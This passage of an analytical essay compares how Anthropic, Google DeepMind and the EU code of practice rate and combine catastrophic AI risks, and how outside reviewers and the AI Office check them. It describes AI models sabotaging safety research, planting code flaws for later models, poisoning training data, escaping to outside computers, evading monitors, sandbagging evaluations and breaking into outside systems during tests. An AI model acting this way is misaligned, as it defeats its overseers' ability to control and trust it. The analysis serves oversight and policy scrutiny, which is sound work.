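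The overall judgment that every risk is low depends only on the highest of the four ratings. In February the highest was "low", for novel weapons, so the other three could all rise to "low" without changing the judgment. In August, two of them rose to "low" and the third moved closer to it.

Adding up the four risks would have shown the change. Anthropic's policy doesn't define the ratings numerically, but if "very low" meant a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe each year and "low" meant one in 1,000, February's ratings would add up to 0.0013. If all four ratings were "low" in August, the most that the table allows, they would add up to 0.004, about three times February's total, even though the worst rating hadn't changed.

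The cost-benefit test needs something like this total. A one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people means 10,000 expected deaths. Benefits may well outweigh such a risk, but calling the risk "low" doesn't show that they do. In February, Anthropic mostly described the benefits of its own existence as a frontier company, which lets it favor especially beneficial uses of AI, make safer practices workable for others, and inform the public. Those benefits bear on whether Anthropic should stay in business, but they help much less in deciding whether to release a particular model, because they would support nearly any release that kept the company competitive.

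### Threats that raise other threats

Adding the four ratings would still misstate the total, because they depend on one another.

The clearest case is sabotage, which Anthropic measured in February by its effect on other catastrophes. The company gave priority to sabotage that would increase the chance of a global catastrophe, of the kind described in its section on automated research, by at least 50% of what it would otherwise be. Call that existing chance *b*, and let *s* be the chance that a model carries out such sabotage. The sabotage then adds

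*s* × 0.5 × *b*.

If *b* is 2% and *s* is 1%, the addition is 0.01 percentage points. If faster AI research then doubles *b* to 4%, the addition also doubles, even though the model is no more likely to sabotage anything. To avoid double counting, *b* must also exclude catastrophes that sabotage would cause.

Anthropic worries that automated research could speed up AI progress so much that "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". If so, a worse rating for automated research suggests that the other three risks may grow, even if their current figures stay the same. Anthropic's policy therefore recommends that the developer of a model that crosses the automated-research threshold be able to show that the model is safe from outside users, thieves backed by powerful states, malicious employees (including the chief executive), and any dangerous goals of its own.

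The ratings also share evidence and safeguards. Anthropic uses Claude in its security work and in building the protections around its models. A misaligned Claude could, in principle, weaken the filters that keep the weapons risk low, so the weapons rating depends on the misalignment rating being about right. OpenAI faces the same problem with models that hide their abilities. Anthropic expects this problem to grow. Under its policy, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider that an AI may have manipulated much of the key evidence. The August report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that training might have fitted the models to the alignment tests. This criticism is useful, but Claude is hardly an independent reviewer.

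One remedy is to state the conditions each rating depends on. A report could rate a risk "low, provided that the models maintaining the filters are not sabotaging them". This is clumsier than "low", but readers could see which ratings would fail if the same condition proved false.

### Misalignment as a property of a computation

The August report also has a new definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz quotes and largely admires. Anthropic defines it as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. The computation must be one that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. It must also influence the model's output, or plausibly be able to, but it counts as misaligned even if nobody observes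 it.

For example, suppose a model reviewing code finds a flaw that would help a later model escape monitoring, and approves the code for that reason. Another model approves the same code because it missed the flaw. Their outputs are identical, but only the first model performed a misaligned computation.

Strictly speaking, then, "aligned" describes a computation, not a model. A model performs an enormous number of computations in different contexts, some perhaps misaligned and most not. Anyone who calls the whole model aligned has already combined judgments about these computations in some way, before considering how to combine threats.

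Mowshowitz would broaden the reference to a constitution to include whatever other developers intend for their models, so that the definition applies outside Anthropic. He would also require that the reasonable person find the computation unjustified on reflection, because breaking a law or departing from the constitution is sometimes right.

Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz cites, raises a more serious difficulty. A model can cause harm, and even bring about misalignment, without being misaligned by this definition. It might carelessly launch a group of assistant programs, or train a new model, whose behavior then goes wrong. Anthropic can reasonably classify such carelessness as a failure of capability, and doing so makes its definition clearer. But the harm to the people affected is the same, so if the misalignment category excludes it, another category has to cover it, and none of the remaining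 three obviously does.

### Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk

Anthropic breaks the risk down using four more terms. Misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think it probably exists. It is *pervasive* if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it needs conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. It is *severe* if it could contribute to one of eight listed pathways to catastrophe. In these pathways, a model quietly withholds effort from safety research, sabotages particular research projects, plants flaws in code to help later models, poisons later models' training data, escapes to outside computers, runs an unauthorized copy of itself inside the company, undermines research at other AI developers, or interferes with decisions in major governments.

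The risk from naturally arising misalignment on these pathways is then a sum over three kinds of misalignment,

risk = Σ *P* × *H* × *U*,

where *P* is the probability that the kind occurs, *H* is the expected catastrophic harm if it does, and *U* is the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic gives verbal estimates for most of the terms.

| Kind of misalignment | *P*, probability | *H*, harm if it occurs | *U*, share not mitigated |
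|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Low: mitigation is likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | No separate estimate | Mitigation is only "somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with probability | Low: mitigation is likely |

In this example with invented numbers, a full catastrophe counts as 1 unit of harm. Known misalignment certainly exists but does little catastrophic harm, so it might contribute 1 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. Unknown context-dependent misalignment might contribute the same amount, 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0002. Unknown pervasive misalignment, with an assumed probability of only 1%, might contribute 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025. Anthropic considers this kind of misalignment the least likely, but here it accounts for most of the total risk of 0.0029.

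Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but helps only if someone can measure the terms. It is also easy to misapply, because *U* has to be the share that goes unmitigated in a world where the misalignment in question exists. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's estimate for pervasive misalignment because, if such misalignment exists and remains unknown, the company's detection methods have already failed, so the company probably hasn't mitigated it either. Raising *U* from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example brings the total to 0.0049.

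Mowshowitz also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is the milder kind. The misalignment might appear when the model is confident that no one is testing it, or when it has a great deal to gain. Even with such a narrow trigger, the model would be misaligned when it matters most.

Much of the argument relies on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. If they did, the absence of observed scheming would show very little. Anthropic's evidence is that the models do badly when they cannot write out their reasoning, and that they are poor at keeping incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning, disguising their actions, and acting only when it is safe to do so. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but is skeptical of the evidence, because a model with strong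 covert capabilities might deliberately underperform on the tests that produced it. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have underestimated these capabilities, and that many of its other claims would fail if it had.

The last two terms in the total are harm through pathways that Anthropic did not list and harm from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers, for instance by training a hidden behavior into a model. Anthropic judges the engineered risk to be "low". A sum of risks cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so, as Mowshowitz notes, this alone would have kept the misalignment rating from being "very low".

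Anthropic defines a total for this one threat and adds up its components, but it doesn't attempt to do the same across the four threats. The formula doesn't extend to them easily, since a misused model may perform no misaligned computation of its own. Still, a common measure such as expected catastrophic harm would at least make a sum possible.

### METR's reviews

METR, a research organization that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, has examined parts of both reports. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the main model covered in the February Risk Report. In May it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It revised each review to account for changes Anthropic was making. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's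 internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The review of the August misalignment section drew on less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can check whether its conclusions follow from its premises, but they mostly have to take the premises on trust. Someone who read February's weapons section this way could not have discovered that the filters were not running for contractors.

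Anthropic's policy sets stricter rules for the reviews it makes compulsory. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like. These rules apply only when a report has significant redactions and covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested a review for the August report.

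METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they already had. The review is based on a much deeper assessment, which used a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

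METR presumably means the test in the policy, which models can meet in either of two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that suggests still more acceleration. Doubling is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold, and a year at double the pace brings two ninefold gains, or 81-fold.

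In July, Anthropic clarified that the comparison is with the actual pace of AI progress before automation, as well as with the pace it would have now without AI's help. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate, and AI brought it back to the old rate, AI would have doubled the pace, but the models would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and progress can hold a steady rate without any runaway. This position is coherent, but a reader who wants to know how much of AI research is now automated would learn more from the comparison with the pace without AI's help.

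If METR is right, "low" and "past the threshold" were both true in July. They are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which should come before the danger is high. But crossing it would have consequences that the low rating doesn't show. The policy would count the model as "highly capable", which triggers the compulsory reviews and Anthropic's commitments about competitors. For example, if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would have to delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk.

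### Cyberattacks and unlisted threats

None of the four ratings covers people who use a model for hacking. Mowshowitz finds this odd in 2026. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks the report needs to deal with them in practice. According to SiliconANGLE, Mythos Preview was the first language model able to find severe software flaws automatically in large numbers. The report therefore has a rating for novel weapons but none for the threat in which the company's models had advanced most conspicuously. It covers hacking mainly under misalignment, when a model breaks into something without permission.

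Anthropic says the policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that other documents, such as its usage policy, cover the rest. This is a fair reason to leave cyber misuse out of a particular report, but the omission limits what the overall judgment can mean, and comparisons between companies can easily mislead. OpenAI's framework tracks cybersecurity, and OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in that category. Anthropic could have a model with equal hacking ability and still accurately report that every risk on its list was low.

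The problem is harder for dangers that nobody has thought of, which Kaplan and Garrick put in a separate category. Anthropic addresses them in the August report under the claim that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Its staff tried to work out how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and listed the eight plausible pathways they found. For each pathway, they argue either that models are unlikely to follow it or that the company would detect and stop the harm in time. They conclude that the risk outside the list is also low.

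Mowshowitz considers the list useful but says that ruling out these eight pathways does not rule out everything else. Many of them require a model that is malicious in a rather dramatic way, whereas the recent failures at OpenAI that led up to the Hugging Face break-in mostly involved incidental harm, including accidental corruption of the training process. A model that accidentally damages safety research while pursuing some other goal can do as much harm as one that sets out to sabotage it.

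He compares the list to test data in machine learning. Researchers test a model on examples it did not see in training, because success on the training examples may not carry over to new ones. Similarly, eight blocked pathways would be good evidence about a ninth only if Anthropic had not designed its defenses with those eight in mind.

Even then, the evidence would be modest. If eight pathways drawn at random all had effective defenses, the true share without them could still be as high as 31%, because at that share all eight would have defenses about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic did not draw its pathways at random, which helps in one respect, because it presumably chose the most likely and most harmful ones, so the rest should matter less. Some of its safeguards are also general. Monitoring that catches a model planting flaws in code might also catch unforeseen behavior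 that leaves similar traces. Anthropic could test this by asking outsiders who have not seen its list to devise new pathways and checking how many its existing safeguards would stop.

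## Google DeepMind's framework: separate capability levels, one acceptance decision

Google DeepMind's framework does not add up the risks or give an overall risk rating, but its process ends with a "risk acceptance determination". Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17 and the newest version Google DeepMind lists, sets the conditions for this step. A model that reaches a dangerous capability level must meet conditions specific to that kind of level, and a body inside Google then decides whether a particular release can go ahead.

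### Five steps

Google first identifies risks by considering what its models can do, how they tend to behave and what access they have. It has settled on four risk domains: CBRN threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research together with misalignment.

The second step assesses risk before mitigation. Google tests the model against a set of "critical capability levels", each the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. Because a model can improve between assessments, Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. For example, if scores on a test typically rise five points between assessments and the critical level is 80, the alert threshold must be 75 or lower.

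Google then applies two kinds of mitigation. Security measures prevent people from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Deployment measures, such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks on users, prevent harm while the model is in use.

In the fourth step, staff estimate the residual risk. They consider how well the safeguards hold up under attack, how many people will have access, how often people have attempted this kind of harm, and what other companies' models already offer. For a model at a critical level, they must add a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The fifth step is the acceptance decision.

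### The capability levels

| Domain | Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Tracked | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| CBRN | Critical | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
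| Harmful manipulation | Critical (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable result | 2+ |
| Research and misalignment | Tracked: stealth and situational awareness | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | None specified |
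| Research and misalignment | Critical: acceleration | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Research and misalignment | Critical: automation | Fully automates the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organization. Google's "2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state.

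The tracked levels are new in version 3.1. They cover harm that is "significant but not severe", and a model that reaches one needs a residual risk assessment but no safety case. They therefore serve a purpose, unlike the lower levels that OpenAI discarded. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, but Google doesn't put a number on "significant" or "severe", so a reader can't tell which word would apply to an attack that killed 200.

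Cyber and manipulation have no tracked level. A model that made moderately damaging attacks much easier, but did not enable severe harm, would therefore reach no level in the cyber domain.

### Where misalignment belongs

Google has reorganized this part of the framework in every version. The May 2024 original had four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies. The February 2025 version dealt with misuse and "deceptive alignment", according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

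Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gave misalignment its own section but called the approach exploratory. The section's levels marked points at which a model could use instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out what would serve a goal, to undermine human control. Google described these levels as "intended for illustration only" and attached no acceptance criteria to them, so the framework had no rule for deciding whether it was acceptable for a model to reach one.

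Version 3.1 supplies a rule that lets a model at the stealth level pass if its safeguards reduce the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or if Google judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that such harm would require. Security must be adequate either way. The rule is an improvement, and it takes account of propensity as well as capability.

The merger with automated research is harder to defend. Google argues that research ability makes several dangers worse. A model that does much of a company's AI research has many chances to sabotage that research, a thief could use the same model to build a stronger one, and faster progress gives everyone less time to respond. These concerns are plausible, but the merger means that both critical levels in the domain measure research ability rather than misalignment.

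Suppose one hypothetical model is excellent at hacking and at hiding what it does, but is no help with AI research. Another hypothetical model speeds up research enormously and has never shown any sign of working against its developers. The second model reaches a critical level in the domain. The first reaches only the tracked level, which by definition concerns less-than-severe harm. Its hacking ability might also put it at the critical level for cyber, but Google treats that level as a misuse risk, so the required safeguards target malicious users outside the company. The unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face without being asked resembled the first model more than the second.

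Version 3.1 treats misalignment as a separate threat only up to the lower tier. Above that, Google uses research ability as a proxy for it. A critical level for stealth would let the framework cover misalignment separately there too, and Google could still keep misalignment and research ability in one domain.

### One decision or several?

The framework has four acceptance rules. Under the first, a model that has reached no capability level poses an acceptable risk, with no further condition. The other three cover models at a misuse level, a critical research level, and the stealth level, and each has one condition about deployment safeguards and another about security.

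Google doesn't quite say that a model that reaches capability levels in two domains must meet both sets of conditions, though that is the natural reading. Such a rule would amount to requiring a pass on every threat. Reviewers are to consider the levels reached and ask whether releasing the model would make harm more likely by no more than an acceptable amount. That wording would allow a combined estimate, but the framework doesn't require one or set a limit on the total.

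The first rule is especially prone to the usual weakness of separate limits. Under this rule, a model just short of every capability level is acceptable without any residual risk assessment, even though it could do moderate harm in several ways.

Google makes its decision about a deployment, so the same model can be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another. The conditions on misuse safeguards apply only when people outside Google get access, so a model with no protection against malicious users might be fine for Google's own staff. The conditions on misalignment safeguards apply to external access and also to "high-risk" internal uses, such as building Google's security infrastructure or automating AI research. A model might therefore be safe enough to use as a public chatbot but not to write the software that monitors later models. In version 3.0, the corresponding rule for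 research covered "large scale" internal use. The new wording is better, because a misaligned model could do a great deal of damage from a single sensitive position.

Benefits appear explicitly in only one place in the rules. A model can satisfy the security condition without the recommended protection if Google judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". This clause could matter in practice because Google publishes open models, under the name Gemma. The clause doesn't waive the other condition, on deployment safeguards. That condition would be hard to meet for an open model at a critical level, since Google notes that people who have the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

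Benefits also influence Google's decisions in a less visible way. Google says mitigations should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and it recommends only security level 2+ for cyber partly because stronger security would slow innovation. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google's framework doesn't require a published explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks, so readers may never learn how much the benefits counted.

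Like Anthropic, Google can rely on marginal risk. If another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google can count its own release as adding little risk. But Google's framework doesn't require the company to report the absolute risk, which can be high even if every developer's release is acceptable by this reasoning.

### Two Gemini models

Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is the simplest case. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* assessed it under version 3 of the framework in four domains (CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation), and also assessed misalignment on an exploratory basis. The model reached no critical level in any of them. Under the first acceptance rule, it therefore posed an acceptable level of severe risk, and the framework required nothing more before release.

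"No critical level reached" works here as a fairly clear overall verdict, but it covers less than it seems to. Version 3.0 had no acceptance criteria for misalignment, so the decision would have been the same whatever the exploratory tests had found.

The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the Pro assessment because Flash is less capable. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, a model card from July 2026, similarly refers back to an evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This inference is reasonable for capability, since a weaker model is unlikely to reach a level that a stronger one missed. It doesn't work for propensity, which *PropensityBench* found to be largely independent of capability. The same problem arises when Google updates a model, because under version 3.1 of the framework only an increase in capability can trigger a new assessment. A retrained model that was more inclined to deceive but no more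 capable would not trigger one, although models already at the stealth level do get periodic reviews.

Gemini 4 Argon shows how much the acceptance decision can depend on the deployment. On September 30, 2026, Google said it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were a select group of trusted cyber defenders in a program called Fairwind. They got the model without its guardrails, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*.

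The small number of users can justify releasing the riskier version first. Suppose one user in 10,000 would try to launch a serious attack. A group of 300 defenders would then include 0.03 attackers on average, even if vetting does nothing. A release to 100 million members of the public would reach about 10,000 attackers, and safeguards that stop 99.9% of them would still leave 10. This calculation is little help in judging misalignment risk, because there the danger comes from the model, and 300 users with access to sensitive networks might give it enough opportunity to cause serious harm.

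The framework lets Google skip the capability assessment for a small, private release, as long as the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a capability level. The published documents don't show whether Google used this exception for Argon.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which followed in October, assesses CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation separately, each with its own threat models, tests and conclusions. The CBRN part also considers whether the model recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed, so the misuse assessment includes a question about misalignment.

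Google assesses research acceleration and misalignment separately, though both appear in a chapter called "Loss of Control". It found that AI was automating some components of research, but people remained involved and there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. That suggests Argon fell short of the acceleration level. Google also gives loss-of-control risk its own "holistic assessment", with a list of key assumptions, and examines alignment, including cheating and overreach, in a further section. The report is therefore more informative about misalignment than the framework's levels, which would have allowed Google to use the research finding in place of most of the misalignment assessment.

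### Who decides what is acceptable?

The framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without specifying who that is. Its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies, by contrast, at least identify the leaders who make the final decision.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security standard but calls the governance section thin. It also objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The wording of the rules supports this criticism. Residual risk is acceptable if safeguards have brought it "to an acceptable level". Google's staff know from this what evidence to consider, but not how much risk is too much, so two careful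 reviewers could agree on every fact about Argon and reach opposite decisions while both following the rules.

The problem is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve developers, found that vague commitments make it hard to predict companies' decisions or tell whether they have kept their promises. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median.

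Google acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is young, which is a fair reason for not offering a formula. Version 3.1 is also slightly firmer than its predecessor, because it drops the words "for example" from its statement of the conditions under which a model at a critical level would be acceptable. Google also uses outside testers, and the Argon report has a section on independent external testing for each of the three kinds of misuse. The testers contribute evidence, but Google still makes the decision.

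Outsiders who review a safety argument can find problems that the developer missed. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's public argument that a model lacked the stealth and situational awareness to scheme against its developers, the same abilities that the new tracked level covers. They warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety case written by the model's own developers, and they raised new concerns that materially affected the scope of this one. Version 3.1 doesn't require this kind of review. Google also promises governments little disclosure. It "aims" to share information when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That commitment doesn't apply if Google decides that its safeguards are sufficient, so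 whether governments are told depends on the judgment that most needs checking.

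## The European code of practice: is each risk, and the whole, acceptable?

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give a regulator their reasons for considering a new model's risks acceptable. They also agree to judge whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is. The code gives no rule for deriving the overall judgment from the individual ones, so a model could pass on every risk even though its overall risk is too high.

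### The code and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that could result from abilities at the frontier of the field. The law presumes that a model is this advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Independent experts led the drafting. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk.

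The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that developers can show compliance by other appropriate methods. The experts who led work on the safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, analyze each one and decide whether they are acceptable.

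### Four compulsory risks

Every signatory must consider four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to design or obtain.
- Loss of control. People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence. The model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
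- Harmful manipulation. The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people making high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples range from major accidents to concentration of power, so a conscientious developer may list many more than four risks.

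The code gives loss of control the same formal status as the other three risks, which mostly concern AI helping malicious people. Signatories must define severity levels for it, whereas Google's 2025 framework treated its misalignment levels as illustrative.

An appendix treats misalignment, along with lawlessness, bias and a tendency to collude with other AI systems, as a possible source of risk rather than as one of the listed risks. It also distinguishes misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values, since a model that does what a fraudster intends may act against human values. One source can contribute to several risks. For example, a deceptive model might both manipulate the public and escape its developer's control. A signatory therefore has to decide whether the resulting risks are acceptable, but does not have to decide whether the model is "aligned".

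Some events fit more than one risk category. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face without a malicious user, it carried out a cyberattack, but this was also a failure of control. A developer could reasonably record the risk of such an event in either category, but if it adds up the risks, recording it in both would count it twice.

### What counts as acceptable

For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on capabilities and, optionally, on propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so the signatory has to describe in advance what a more dangerous model would look like. The signatory must also outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

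Making propensity optional is a weakness, especially for loss of control. Two models might be equally good at evading oversight, and so fall in the same tier, even if one tries it a hundred times as often.

The signatory must then apply its criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people or models get around. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't give a size. In the earlier example of two models, a margin of one fifth changed model B from passing on every threat to failing on every threat, so a developer's choice of margin can determine the verdict.

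A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or it can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Where necessary, it must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The measures that set out these rules don't mention benefits, whereas Anthropic explicitly weighs benefits when deciding whether a risk is justified.

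### From each risk to the whole

The code requires signatories to determine whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk are acceptable". It doesn't define overall systemic risk, set a limit for it, or provide weights for combining its parts. Signatories apply their criteria to each risk separately, and the code doesn't explain how to use the results to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable.

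Model B scores 0.9 on each of three threats, just under the limit of 1, but its total of 2.7 exceeds the overall limit of 2. The invented developer chose that overall limit itself. A signatory that set no such limit, and took "overall" to mean only that each risk is acceptable, would release B. I would be surprised if the drafters meant this, since the separate reference to overall risk would then add nothing, but the code contains no formula that rules it out.

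Separate limits guarantee an overall limit only if their sum does not exceed it. Three limits of 1 add up to 3, so to guarantee a total of at most 2, the developer would have to lower each to about 0.67. It would then reject some models unnecessarily, such as one that scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of only 1. A safety margin of one third would have the same effect, while a margin of one fifth would still allow a total of 2.4. The possible total also rises with each added risk. If the developer found three more risks and the model scored 0.9 on all six, the total would be 5.4 with every risk still under its limit.

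There are good reasons not to impose one formula on every company. The code lets developers describe one risk as "moderate", another as unlikely but high in impact, and a third as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. Nobody can add these up without a common unit. The risks can also trigger one another. The code lists this among the characteristics to consider when identifying risks, but its acceptance rules give no method for handling it.

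The code does combine risk across versions of a model. Its definition of "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced and those with few safeguards. OpenAI could not, for example, judge Astra by the restricted version that ordinary users get and ignore the version for vetted defenders.

Signatories must also describe how they will use their tiers to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable. So each company's framework arguably has to include a rule for combining risks, although the code doesn't provide one.

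### What signatories have published

The published frameworks cover the separate risks better than the total risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for the same four risks as the code. But neither Google's framework nor Anthropic's policy sets a limit on total risk, so a reader could not tell from them whether model B would pass.

Signatories must give their full frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. For each model, they must also give it a report that justifies the decision and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Stating those conditions would expose dependencies like the one in Anthropic's ratings, where weapons risk is rated low on the assumption that Claude isn't weakening the filters. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic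 risk.

The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and ITPro quotes its objection that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta still has to assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, but it has not made the code's promise to judge those risks as a whole.

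### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also have a model restricted or recalled. But the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice". Those discussions could produce a working interpretation of overall risk that other companies and the public never see. As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on how to combine the risks.

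The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them.

OpenAI and Anthropic then faced questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into outside systems. The AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission later asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The Commission also asked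 about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had found with Astra.

By December 6 the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies, perhaps from December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

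Any case might depend on the Act's exemption for research, because the break-ins happened during tests. Legal experts doubt that the Act applies to them, while Bloomberg's sources suggested that they could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The scope of the exemption matters more for loss of control than for the misuse risks. Most people who want to misuse a model have to wait for its release, but a model can escape control while its developer is still testing it. A broad exemption would therefore leave much of the loss-of-control risk outside the law, even though signatories have promised to assess all four compulsory risks throughout development.

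The AI Office also has limited means to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit. Uuk summarizes an open letter objecting that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and urging the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

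### California's single label

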